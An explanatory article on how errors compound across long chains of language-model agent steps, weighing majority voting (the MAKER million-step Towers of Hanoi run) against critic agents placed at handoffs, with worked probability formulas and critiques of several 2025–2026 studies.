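# Critic and voting agents against compounding errors in long chains of language-model steps

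## Chains of model steps and agents that check them

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, works on a task by repeatedly acting and looking at the result. Most actions are calls to tools, such as searching the web, querying a database or running code. Long tasks take many such rounds, and most rounds build on earlier ones, so a mistake near the start can spoil everything after it. Some developers add agents that vote on each result or criticise it before the work continues. Researchers disagree about whether this works better than giving the same computing power to one good agent. The tasks have become very long. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem,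 the 17th-century conjecture that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as having four parts: a language model that does the reasoning, a set of tool calls it can make, a memory, and a rule that turns the history so far into the next action. The history begins with the task description. The agent picks an action, the environment (such as a website or a folder of files) returns an observation, and the program adds both to the history, which the model reads before the agent picks again. If the history outgrows the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, the program cuts some of it.

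A step takes the current state of a task and produces an updated state. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of booking a flight. The agent looks up the times, baggage allowance and reviews for each airline, applies any discounts, and then chooses. At every step it retrieves some information and combines it with what it already has. A chain is a sequence of steps in which each takes the results of earlier ones as its input. One agent can carry out the whole chain, or a different agent can take each step and pass its text to the next, an arrangement engineers usually call a pipeline.

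### How a wrong figure travels

Many of the mistakes in such chains are hallucinations, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as plausible but false statements generated by language models. This definition doesn't specify what a statement should be checked against. If a model reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no address, a researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination, while one who studies general knowledge might not. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), which uses this example, proposes setting the standard in advance by choosing a reference, such as a source document, a database or the true state of the agent's surroundings, and a rule for which source to trust when two conflict. An output contains a hallucination if at least one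 of its claims is false by that standard; a claim that the reference cannot settle counts as unknown. The paper also distinguishes hallucinations from planning errors, which can ruin a chain too, since an agent can have all its facts right and still choose a bad next move.

In an invented example, three steps produce an investment note on a maker of heat pumps. The reference is the firm's annual report, which gives last year's sales as 40,800 units. The first step misstates this as 48,000. The second step finds that the firm sold 40,000 units the year before and calculates growth of 20% instead of the correct 2%. The final step recommends that the client pay for a second factory.

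Only one of these steps went wrong. The division in the middle is correct for the numbers it received, and a second factory may well be sensible for a firm growing at 20% a year. Sinha and colleagues measure step accuracy, which is whether each update was correct given the state before it, even if that state was wrong, and task accuracy, which is whether the model completed the whole task without a mistake. The heat-pump note scores two out of three on step accuracy and fails on task accuracy. The error has also become harder to see, because a sentence about strong demand justifying a second factory contains no number to look up. Anyone with the annual report open would catch "48,000 units" in seconds.

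Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a pipeline of four agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer) to answer questions about company filings. They planted false figures in the researcher's output and tracked them through the later steps. In their opening illustration, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true value is $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from the false figure, and the writer attributes the rise to supply-chain disruption. The reviewer has no access to the filing and can check only whether the text is internally consistent. It is, so the reviewer approves it as sound analysis.

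They describe the whole process as a Markov chain, a random process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. In snakes and ladders, for example, a player's next square depends only on the current square and the next roll of the dice. A pipeline resembles this if each agent receives only its predecessor's latest text. The analyst cannot tell whether the researcher read the filing carefully or guessed, because it receives the same sentence either way.

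A single agent that rereads its history at every step is a different kind of process. At step 40 it may still have the annual report in its context, along with its own misreading of it, and either could influence what it does next. The process still has the Markov property if we define the state as the entire history, but that state grows with every step and never repeats, so the convenient Markov-chain formulas are mostly no longer useful.

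### The arithmetic of long chains

The simplest model of a chain has just two states, right and wrong. While the chain is right, each step keeps it right with probability p and sends it wrong with probability e, the per-step error rate, so that p = 1 - e. Once wrong, it stays wrong. The chance that a chain of n steps ends right is then p multiplied by itself n times:

success = p^n

Engineers have long used this rule, known as Lusser's law, for machines whose parts must all work. An O'Reilly article applies it to agents: if ten agents work in sequence and each is right 98% of the time, the final result is right only 81.7% of the time.

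A longer chain might have 50 less reliable steps, each with a 5% chance of error. Then p is 0.95, and the chance that the whole chain finishes correctly is 0.95^50, or about 8%, although each step alone looks dependable. This fall in the chance of success as steps are added is called error compounding.

The formula also gives the length at which a chain's success rate drops below a chosen value s. Sinha and colleagues call this the horizon length and derive it as ln(s)/ln(p), rounded up. For a success rate of one half and p = 0.95, it is 14 steps. If the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the horizon rises to 69 steps, and the 50-step chain succeeds about 61% of the time instead of 8%. This is their main reason for thinking that small gains in accuracy, which look unimpressive on short tests, can help a great deal on long tasks. It also makes methods that remove errors between steps attractive,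 even at some expense.

Very long chains need extremely reliable steps. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the AI company's original version of the proof, for which its model Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. If the final result needed all of them and each had a 99.99% chance of being right, all of them would be right only about 5% of the time. The project avoided this problem because Claude wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer mechanically checks every step, so an invalid argument could not pass. Lean is an external check, meaning a test that does not rely on a language model's judgment. No comparable check exists for a recommendation to build a factory, so other agents usually do the checking.

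The formula rests on three assumptions:

- **Constant rate.** Step 50 is exactly as likely to go wrong as step 1.
- **Independence.** Success or failure at one step does not change the odds at another, as it would if one confusing document tripped up several steps together.
- **No repair.** A chain that has gone wrong never returns to a correct state.

Sinha and colleagues adopt all of these assumptions for illustration, and researchers dispute how well the assumptions describe real models. For instance, *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) found that hallucination decreased on average as a text passed from agent to agent.

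### Ways for agents to check one another

In voting, several agents answer the same question separately, and the most common answer wins. For example, three agents might each read the heat-pump maker's report, and if two of them return 40,800, that figure is passed to the next step. A critic reads another agent's output and accepts it, rejects it or asks for a revision. Agents can also discuss as peers, reading one another's answers and revising their own over several rounds. In another arrangement, a coordinator divides the work among agents, reviews their output and assembles the result.

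Developers already use most of these designs. In *Building effective agents*, the programmer Simon Willison summarises Anthropic's list of common designs, which includes voting, a model that checks another's work, and an "orchestrator" that hands out tasks and combines the results. The choice between voting and a critic depends partly on what a step produces. Votes are easy to count if the answer is a number or a yes or no. Three separately written recommendations will rarely match word for word, so somebody has to decide which of them agree, whereas a critic can work on a single draft.

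The terms vary between studies, and some can mislead. Kim and colleagues compare a single agent with four kinds of team, which they call independent, decentralized (peers in debate), centralized (under a coordinator) and hybrid. In the "independent" team, the program only joins the agents' outputs together, without comparing them or counting a majority. This is not voting, so poor results for that team are no evidence against voting. They also classify an agent that reflects on its own work as a single agent, because all the reasoning happens in one place.

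The classic argument for voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement of it. A group chooses by majority between two alternatives, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that each member has the same probability of being right, that this probability is greater than one half, and that members are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is correct increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1 as the group grows without limit.

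With three voters, each right 95% of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.857 + 0.135 ≈ 0.993

Majority voting reduces the error rate from 5% to about 0.7%. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, which is worse than a single voter.

Two voters added to a group of odd size can change the result only if the existing majority was a single vote. In that case, one existing member can be treated as holding the deciding vote, with everyone else's votes cancelling out. The new voters correct an error if that member is wrong and both of them are right, which has probability (1 - p)p². They introduce an error if the member is right and both of them are wrong, which has probability p(1 - p)². One half is the dividing line because the first probability is larger exactly when p exceeds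 one half. At p = 0.95, the new voters are 19 times as likely to correct an error as to introduce one.

Language models do not fit the theorem well. Independence is a strong condition, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, voters who never communicate can still be wrong together if they share the same evidence. Questions for a model also tend to have more than two possible answers, which can help. When OpenAI researchers asked a popular chatbot for the title of a colleague's dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong. A vote would have found no majority among them, which is at least a warning of an error.

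### Total compute and waiting time

Checking can add to both total compute and waiting time. Total compute is all the work the models do, and it largely determines the bill. Waiting time depends mostly on sequential depth, the number of model calls that must happen one after another. In the 50-step chain, voting uses more compute than a critic but takes less time. If each step takes one call, a single agent makes 50 calls with a depth of 50. Three voters at every step make 150 calls, but they can run in parallel, so the depth is still 50 if ordinary code counts the votes. One critic after every step brings the total to 100 calls, and because it can't start until the step is finished, the depth is also 100, not counting reruns of rejected steps.

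Dozens of agents took 11 days to produce the original Fermat proof. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that a formalization with the company's newer model took 30 hours, about a ninth as long. The larger team may not explain the whole difference, because the model had changed too. The faster run may also have used more computation, since a thousand agents working for 30 hours could easily do more in total than a few dozen working for 11 days.

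People who build and study these systems disagree about how to handle a chain like the 50-step one. Advocates of voting would have several agents answer every step separately, because a majority can be right far more often than any of its members, and this benefit recurs at each step. Advocates of critics would rather check each result before it passes to the next step, while a false figure can still be looked up. Others think one capable agent with the same compute and access to its whole history will correct itself about as well as any team.

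## The case for voting on every step

The best evidence for voting is a run of 1,048,575 model steps without an error by a system called MAKER, described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). Meyerson and colleagues expect a system with a 1% error rate per step to fail after about 100 steps of a million-step task. To prevent this, they sample a small, cheap model several times on every step, so that an error rarely reaches the next one. The usual response is to build a better model.

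Meyerson and colleagues used the Towers of Hanoi as their test. In this puzzle, the player must move a stack of different-sized disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D - 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the chain. Ten disks need 1,023 moves and twenty need 1,048,575. Researchers at Apple had already tried the puzzle on leading models. Meyerson and colleagues report that those models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but that their success rate fell steeply to zero beyond that.

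### One move per agent

MAKER gives every move to a fresh agent. The agent receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but no record of earlier moves. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The agent replies with its move and the resulting position, both in a fixed format, and the program passes them to the next agent.

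Before counting a reply as a vote, the program checks it for two "red flags": excessive length and incorrect formatting. It throws a flagged reply away and asks again. Meyerson and colleagues advise against repairing a badly formatted reply, even though the intended move is often still readable, because in their early trials a model that broke the format had often become confused earlier in its reasoning.

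The program then counts identical replies and stops when one answer has k more votes than any other. This rule is called first-to-ahead-by-k voting. With k = 3, three identical replies settle the step immediately. If one of the first three differs, the score is 2–1 and the program needs at least two more votes, whereas a fixed panel of three would have stopped there. The program therefore takes extra votes only on steps where the replies disagree. The rule follows the statistician Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which on average needs the fewest samples to reach a given level of reliability.

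### The chance that the right answer wins

A vote between two answers works like the gambler's ruin problem, in which two gamblers start with k coins each and bet one coin per round until one of them has none left. In MAKER, each vote goes to the right answer with probability p and to the wrong one with probability 1 - p. The right answer's lead goes up or down by one with every vote, and voting ends when the lead reaches k or -k.

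This assumes the worst case, in which all the wrong replies agree with one another. Real replies can be wrong in many ways, but Meyerson and colleagues calculate the worst case because nobody has a closed formula for a race among many candidates.

Take any order of votes in which the right answer wins, and suppose that it contains w wrong votes. It must then contain w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1-p)^w. Now swap every vote. The result is a race that the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w × (1-p)^(w+k). The original is more likely than its mirror image by a factor of (p/(1-p))^k, and w has dropped out. Every race that the right answer wins has exactly one mirror image, so the same factor gives the overall odds of a right decision against a wrong one. Written as a probability, this is:

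chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1-p)/p)^k)

In the 50-step chain, each reply is right 95% of the time, so the odds that a single reply is right are 19 to 1. Requiring an answer to lead by three votes raises those odds to 19³, or 6,859 to 1, and cuts the error rate per step from 5% to about 0.015%.

This takes few votes. Each vote moves the lead by p - (1-p) = 2p - 1 on average, which is 0.9 here, so a lead of three takes about 3/0.9 = 3.3 votes. A fixed majority of three is wrong about 0.7% of the time. The race uses about a tenth more votes and makes about one fiftieth as many errors.

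### Longer chains need only slightly more votes

A chain of n steps succeeds if every vote does:

success = (1 + ((1-p)/p)^k)^(-n)

With k = 1 the first reply always wins, and the formula reduces to p^n. The table applies the formula to the 50-step chain and to a chain as long as the 20-disk puzzle with a 1% error rate.

| Lead required (k) | Votes per step at p = 0.95 | Success over 50 steps | Votes per step at p = 0.99 | Success over 1,048,575 steps |
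|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8% | 1 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 87% | 2.0 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 99.3% | 3.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.4 | 99.96% | 4.1 | 99% |

A lead of three votes is enough to raise the short chain's probability of success from 0.08 to about 0.993. The long chain usually fails with a lead of three but almost always succeeds with a lead of four.

Each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds at every step by p/(1-p), which is 19 when p is 0.95. One more vote therefore pays for a chain about 19 times as long. This is why the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a target success rate t, the smallest sufficient lead is:

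k = ln(t^(-1/n) - 1) / ln((1-p)/p), rounded up

At p = 0.95 and a target of 95%, the 50-step chain needs a lead of k = 3. A chain of 1,048,575 steps, about 21,000 times as long, needs only twice that lead, k = 6.

If one reply costs c, the whole task costs about:

cost = c × n × k / (2p - 1)

Since k grows with the logarithm of n, the total cost grows as n × ln(n), only a little faster than the number of steps. The waiting time grows in proportion to n if the votes on each step run in parallel. Discarding replies raises the cost, which must be divided by the share of replies that pass the check. The denominator, 2p - 1, shrinks as p approaches 0.5, so weak models need many votes. With p = 0.55, the 50-step chain would need a lead of 35 to reach 95%, and about 350 votes per step.

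The approach descends from the mathematician John von Neumann's designs for reliable machines made of unreliable parts. As *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) recounts, these designs placed majority elements after every level of a circuit and needed redundancy that grew with the logarithm of the circuit's size. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) fits MAKER into a newer theory of this kind, with the reservation that the theory assumes local checks that settle a claim with certainty, while MAKER's votes only make an error improbable.

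### Why the steps have to be small

Developers already use majority votes on pieces of work larger than a single step. Some coding systems, for example, generate many complete programs and vote among them. Meyerson and colleagues argue that voting becomes too expensive as the pieces grow, because two samples must match to count as votes for the same answer.

Suppose that each agent carries out m steps and the program votes on the whole block. A sample gets the block right with probability p^m. The strongest rival is a block with one particular mistake in it, which has probability (1-p) × p^(m-1). The ratio between the two is still p/(1-p), so the vote is as good at choosing between them as before. But together they account for only p^(m-1) of all samples. The rest contain other mistakes and match hardly anything, so the program pays for them and learns almost nothing. The cost becomes:

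cost = c × n × k / (p^(m-1) × (2p - 1))

In the 50-step chain, voting on every step takes about 167 calls and succeeds 99.3% of the time. Voting on complete 50-step chains can match that reliability with a lead of only two votes, because there is just one decision to get right. But only 8% of the samples are either the correct chain or its main rival, so this method requires generating roughly 1,360 steps. Longer blocks are impractical. At a 1% error rate, about one in 23,000 samples of a 1,000-step block would be useful.

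The penalty depends on requiring the whole sequence to match. Many chains would match if the vote covered only the final recommendation in the heat-pump note, whether to build the factory. But chains with quite different mistakes could then reach the same wrong recommendation, and the formula's assumption about the strongest rival would no longer hold.

### A million moves

The puzzle made it easy to choose a model and a value of k in advance. The strategy determines the right move at every point, so Meyerson and colleagues could work out the correct input to any step without playing through the earlier ones. They tested several models on random samples of steps, with different numbers of disks. Some small models without built-in reasoning made about as few errors as more advanced reasoning models. More important for the argument, error rates stayed roughly level as the number of disks rose.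 The formulas require p to be constant.

They then used the cost formula to compare models at a target success rate of 95%. Among the proprietary models, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest expected cost, saving thousands of dollars, although gpt-4.1-nano was cheaper per token and o3-mini made fewer errors. The open model gpt-oss-20B looked even cheaper, but they chose gpt-4.1-mini because OpenAI's service was more dependable over millions of calls.

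The calibration gave k = 3. By the formula, a lead of three meets the 95% target at this length if the error rate is below about 0.36%. To check whether repeated samples went wrong on the same steps, the authors ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random steps. No step was wrong in both runs. This is good evidence against widespread shared errors but weak evidence about rare ones. If the model usually got one particular step in every 10,000 wrong, a sample of this size would miss the problem more than a third of the time, and the full puzzle would contain about a hundred such steps.

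In the full run, the program requested at least three replies for each step, or more than 3.1 million in all. It took the first at temperature 0, which makes the model choose its most probable words, and the others at 0.1 to allow a little variation. All 1,048,575 moves were correct. After the first three rounds, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as the theory predicts, so the disputed steps added very little to the total number of requests. The run would also have been perfect under a simpler rule in which the first answer to get three votes wins.

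This was one run, so we can't estimate from it how often MAKER would finish without an error. But it included over a million separate votes, which is a serious test of the method on this kind of step.

#### The step that took 18 rounds

The program came closest to failing at step 10,241, where it needed 18 votes to reach a decision, far more than at any other step. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top. The third peg held disks 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2, so disk 2 was on top. The right move was to place it on disk 13, which was the only disk on the middle peg. In the sample replies for both wrong candidates, the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it.

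These two replies proposed the same move, but one put 13 at the beginning of the list in the resulting position and the other put it at the end. MAKER counts votes together only if both the move and the position match exactly, so the support for a single misreading was split between two answers. This made it easier for the right answer to win. However, its lead kept growing in more samples drawn after the decision, so the outcome was probably not a fluke.

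*From Discovery to Decision* (2026) calculates how much difference such a split can make. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, abstains 10% of the time and is wrong the other 60%. With 16 replies, the most common answer is right only 7.4% of the time if all the wrong replies agree, but 88.7% of the time if they are spread evenly over 32 different answers. MAKER's formula assumes that all wrong replies agree, so its predictions are conservative for a given p.

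#### What discarding replies achieved

The authors allowed replies of up to 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) for the first two votes on each step, to see what long replies looked like. About one in 1,000 short replies was wrong, compared with roughly one in ten of those longer than about 700 tokens. At step 539,011, for example, the model treated moving disk 2 as legal although disk 1 lay on top of it. It then found three legal moves where, according to its instructions, there should have been one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the token limit.

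Long replies were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average error rate, and k would have been three either way. The benefit was fewer shared errors. If mistakes were independent, there should have been no more than one or two steps in the whole puzzle on which the first two votes were both wrong. Allowing long replies produced many more, especially when bad formatting was also repaired. Discarding suspect replies, with a limit of 750 tokens in the main run, removed some of these double errors. A model that gives a confused reply on one attempt seems more likely to do so on the next, so a vote would count the same confusion twice.

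### What small contexts do without votes

MAKER combines two changes: it gives each agent very little to read, and it has agents vote on each step. The small context keeps the error rate from rising as the chain gets longer, because an agent's input at step 900,000 looks much like the input at step 9, and no agent has to read earlier reasoning, whether right or wrong.

Small contexts alone would not have been nearly enough. Even if the error rate stays at one in 1,000, a chain has only an even chance of getting through about 700 steps without a mistake, and effectively no chance of getting through a million. Voting closes that gap. Meyerson and colleagues did not test voters that read the full history, so it is harder to say how well voting would work without small contexts. Presumably p would fall as the chain went on, and the votes would become more expensive and less reliable, but the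 experiment doesn't show exactly how much each method contributed.

Software developers use decomposition without voting. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a main agent that breaks each stage of a project into small tasks and gives each to a fresh subagent, so that early mistakes and irrelevant details don't build up in the context. Meyerson and colleagues also see a safety benefit in decomposition. An agent that has one narrow job and sees only a small part of the task is easier to audit and contain, and agents that work separately have less opportunity to collude.

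Small contexts work in the puzzle because three short lists of disks contain everything the next agent needs. Few tasks have such a short and complete summary. In *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, He (2026) examined 600 records of AI research agents at work and measured how many search results they carried forward. Even when a search returned a single result, the agent's next turn mentioned it only 57% of the time. If every handoff between agents loses findings at this rate, adding a layer of agents that summarise for others would lose many more.

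The figure probably overstates the problem, since an agent that ignores a useless search result has lost nothing. He also sees an advantage in the division of labour, because an error in a temporary agent's context disappears along with the agent. But a vote can't restore a finding that an earlier summary left out. If the note on the heat-pump maker doesn't mention that a large customer has just cancelled its orders, five agents reading it can all reason correctly and still agree on the wrong recommendation.

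### How much the puzzle gave away

Meyerson and colleagues chose the Towers of Hanoi because they could increase its length at will and see how far a model's existing ability would extend. That is their reply to the objection that nobody needs a language model for a puzzle that a few lines of code can solve, and that the experiments excluded models that could use tools. They also defend requiring perfection, even if most real work can tolerate a few errors, because it exposes rare kinds of failure that a more forgiving test would hide and because some safety-critical systems can't tolerate any errors.

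A more damaging objection is that the authors put the strategy in every prompt, so the agents only had to apply it. The authors did this deliberately, to study execution (carrying out a plan) separately from insight (coming up with one). They add that this was the strategy the models suggested most often when nobody supplied one. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) acknowledges that MAKER executes a known plan, and that the next step is to apply the method to planning and generating ideas.

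Meyerson and colleagues also decided in advance what counted as a step. In the puzzle, a step is obviously one move. In the investment note, deciding to look up last year's sales figure is already a good part of the analysis, and two capable agents might divide the work quite differently. Meyerson and colleagues call finding good steps automatically an open problem. They are hopeful because every computation breaks down into tiny operations on a chip, so there may be some level between those operations and the whole task at which the pieces are small and can still be expressed in language. This reasoning doesn't establish that such a level exists for a given task, and they say it remains to be seen which tasks will be hard to break down this way.

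Voting also requires deciding which answers match, which is trivial for moves but not for written recommendations. The paper's proposed solution is to have another language model judge whether two answers mean the same thing. That would work in many cases, but the judge could introduce errors into a mechanism meant to remove them, and the formulas do not account for those errors.

### When the right answer is not the likeliest

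The last condition is the hardest to get around. The model has to give the right answer more often than any other single answer, though not necessarily more than half the time. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves that the right answer will then win with enough independent votes, however many alternatives there are. If some wrong answer is more likely than the right one, extra votes make the wrong result more certain.

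An average error rate can hide such steps. Suppose that 49 of the 50 steps in the example have the usual 5% error rate, but on one confusing step the model is right only 40% of the time and its wrong replies are all the same. Without voting, the chain succeeds about 3% of the time. With k = 3 it succeeds about 23% of the time, still far below 99.3%. With k = 10 the other 49 steps almost never fail, but the confusing step goes wrong 98% of the time, so the chain succeeds less than 2% of the time, which is worse than without voting.

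Steps that a model gets wrong more often than right are common in some kinds of work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had a model judge repeatedly whether coding agents' work met particular criteria, and the model was usually wrong on about a fifth of them. On those criteria, a single vote was correct 10.5% of the time and a majority of five 4.4% of the time. A majority of nine was never correct, but that seems to follow from the method, since the same nine runs apparently decided which criteria belonged in the group. The more useful result is that the group made up about a fifth of the criteria, because a chain with several such judgments would be likely to go wrong however many votes were taken on each.

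Voting does worse on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 difficult science questions and found that majority voting hurt on 57% of them for one model and 66% for the other. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that as votes from repeated samples of one model increase, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one. For voting to keep a chain correct, the right answer has to be the most common one at every step.

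Meyerson and colleagues would say that a difficult science question is not a small step and should be broken up until the model is usually right on each part. This is a fair reply if someone knows how to break it up. For easy steps that the model gets wrong for no apparent reason, like step 10,241, they propose rewording the prompt between votes, adding noise to it or using different models. Using different models may help less than hoped, because they can share a misconception. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

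### Attempts on less tidy tasks

Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt to remove some of these limits by building a more general version of MAKER. They tested it on multiplying two five-digit or two six-digit numbers, which is difficult for language models without a calculator. Some agents propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and others vote on the proposals. The system repeats this until the parts are small enough to solve or it reaches a fixed depth. It then solves the parts and combines the results, with another vote each time. Because the voters choose among written candidates, the candidates no longer have to match exactly.

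With gpt-4.1-mini in every role, accuracy rose with k, reaching 100% for five-digit numbers and 95% for six-digit ones. This shows that agents can vote on a plan, not only on a move. But multiplication is a favorable case, because it has one right answer and well-known ways of dividing the work.

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) at Lyzr, a company that sells AI agents, apply the idea to business software. Their system divides a task into small actions and sends each one to several different models in parallel. It then groups the answers by meaning, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The system chooses the answer with the largest group, and asks for more answers if the result is close. Assuming a 5% error rate and independent mistakes, they calculate that five votes reduce the error rate to 0.11%,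 and that going up to 13 can reduce it to 3.4 errors per million, the "Six Sigma" standard from manufacturing.

They apply the system to financial documents, customer-support routing and contract analysis, and report a 14,700-fold improvement in reliability over a single agent at 80% lower cost. Dividing the assumed 5% error rate by 3.4 per million gives the same factor, so the improvement was probably calculated from the theory rather than measured separately. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and wrong answers are varied, both of which are questionable for models trained on much of the same text.

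Their definition of a suitable action narrows the claim further. Each action must have a single correct output that the input fully determines and that can be checked objectively. Choosing the right department for a customer's email usually qualifies, as does copying a sales figure from an annual report, but recommending a second factory doesn't. Even the sales figure could cause difficulty, because a system that groups answers by similarity of meaning might well count the nearly identical sentences "the firm sold 40,800 units" and "the firm sold 48,000 units" as votes for the same answer.

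## The case for critics between steps

Critics don't have to match answers, because each reads a single draft. Their advocates would place one at every handoff between agents, so that most agents do the work and a minority check it. These advocates think the timing of a check matters as much as its quality, because an error becomes harder to find once the next agent has built on it.

### How errors become harder to find

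Singh and Pawar tried to measure this with their pipeline of researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer. They distinguish four states of an error. It starts as a raw fact that the researcher copied wrongly, becomes a derived figure when the analyst calculates with it, and becomes narrative when the writer explains the result. They call the error invisible once the reviewer has approved the report.

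The study planted 346 errors in the researcher's answers to 140 questions, moving dollar amounts up or down by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. Two checkers then looked for the errors at every stage. One was OpenAI's gpt-4o, acting as an auditor without access to the company's filing. The other was a simple program that compared the numbers in the text with the true ones.

| Text examined | Errors found by gpt-4o | Errors found by the program |
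|---|---|---|
| Researcher's facts | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's narrative | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% |

The largest drop in detection comes when the analyst turns facts into calculations. The last stage makes almost no difference, because the reviewer changes little of the text. Both checkers missed 23.7% of the errors in the final report, compared with 2.3% at the start. At least one checker still found 70.5% of the errors at all four stages, so "invisible" is too strong a word for errors in the final report.

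A better critic catches more errors but still misses some. Singh and Pawar tested four more models on finding the errors when they were still in the raw facts. The weakest, Llama 3 70B, found 51.4% and the strongest, Qwen3.5, found 87.0%. Qwen3.5 caught 98% of the false percentages but only 86% of the false dollar amounts. A model can often tell that a profit margin is implausible, but a cost figure for a large company can be 13% too high and still look plausible, so it has to be checked against the filing.

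Late checks may also cause harm in less direct ways. In the mathematical model of *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief*, false claims spread through a network of agents while the verifiers are still working. Corrections that arrive too late or are too strong can then make the agents' beliefs swing back and forth instead of settling.

### What checks at the handoffs achieved

In their main experiment, Singh and Pawar rebuilt the pipeline with Google's gemini-2.5-flash and ran three versions of it. One had no checks, one had a check after the last agent, and one had the same check at each of the three handoffs. At a handoff, the check marked any false number and told the next agent the correct value. Without checks, 60.7% of the planted errors survived into the final report, compared with 58.4% with the check at the end and 16.2% with checks at the handoffs. The share of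 reports with no planted errors rose from 18.6% without checks to 68.6% with checks at the handoffs.

This is strong evidence that early correction works, but weaker evidence that critics do. The program that checked the numbers already had the true values, so it was an external check rather than a critic. It flagged a correct number only once in 266 interventions, and no language model without the filing could match that error rate.

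The comparison with the final check is also unfair. Singh and Pawar write that their design isolates the effect of placement, but the final check could only detect errors, because no agent came after it to correct them. Its survival rate was bound to be close to that of the pipeline with no checks. In a fairer comparison, the report would have gone back for correction after the final check. The result would probably have been much better than 58.4%, since a similar program found 67.1% of the errors in the first experiment's finished reports.

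Singh and Pawar also calculate an escape probability for each boundary, the share of errors that the check there doesn't flag. It is 24.6% between researcher and analyst, 48.3% between analyst and writer, and 89.3% between writer and reviewer. Multiplying the three gives a predicted survival rate of 10.6%. They attribute the gap between this and the measured rate of 16.2% to rounding and format changes, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B".

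A deeper problem is that the multiplication assumes each check has a fresh chance of catching what the earlier ones missed. The first check flagged 75.4% of the errors and all three together flagged only 76.9%, so the later checks were mostly flagging the same errors again. Only 24.6% of the false values were still in the text when the third check ran. It flagged 10.7% of the original errors, or about 43% of those that remained. An error in a narrative therefore has roughly a 57% chance of escaping, not 89%. That is still much worse than the 22% or so at the first boundary by the same calculation.

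The first check had another advantage, because every error was planted just before it. Singh and Pawar advise developers with limited resources to check the first handoff and skip the last. This makes sense if most errors come from the agent that reads the sources. But in a chain like the 50-step example, any step can introduce an error, so each handoff is the first chance to catch an error from the step before it.

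Correcting errors proved harder than detecting them. In 87 of the 266 cases that the checks caught, the next agent removed the false number without replacing it with the right one. Partly for this reason, the reports averaged 3.93 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.44 for the version with a final check. The judge scored internal consistency without seeing the true figures, so a consistent report based on a false number could score higher than an accurate report with a number missing.

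### Later agents that can see the question

Some errors disappear without any critic. In the unchecked pipeline, about 39% of the planted values didn't reach the final report. An agent may leave a number out, or correct it if it has enough information to do so.

The agents in *Hallucination Cascade* had more information than those in Singh and Pawar's pipeline, because each one received the original question and all earlier answers before writing its own. The researchers ran 500 chains of two or three agents on topics such as photosynthesis and black holes. They split each answer into separate claims and scored how poorly each was supported, using a set of reference facts and a language model as judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272 in chains of three, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in chains of two.

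These averages don't prove that depth caused the improvement. Each position's score matches one model's score to six decimal places, so GPT-5.3 seems to have always gone first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The score might have fallen simply because the later models hallucinated less.

Another test, with the models in different orders, helps to distinguish between the two explanations. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 or 0.338, clearly better than the model's score of about 0.42 when it went first. Seeing earlier answers therefore seems to help. The choice of the last model also mattered, since chains ending with LLaMA-3-70B scored 0.263 and 0.271.

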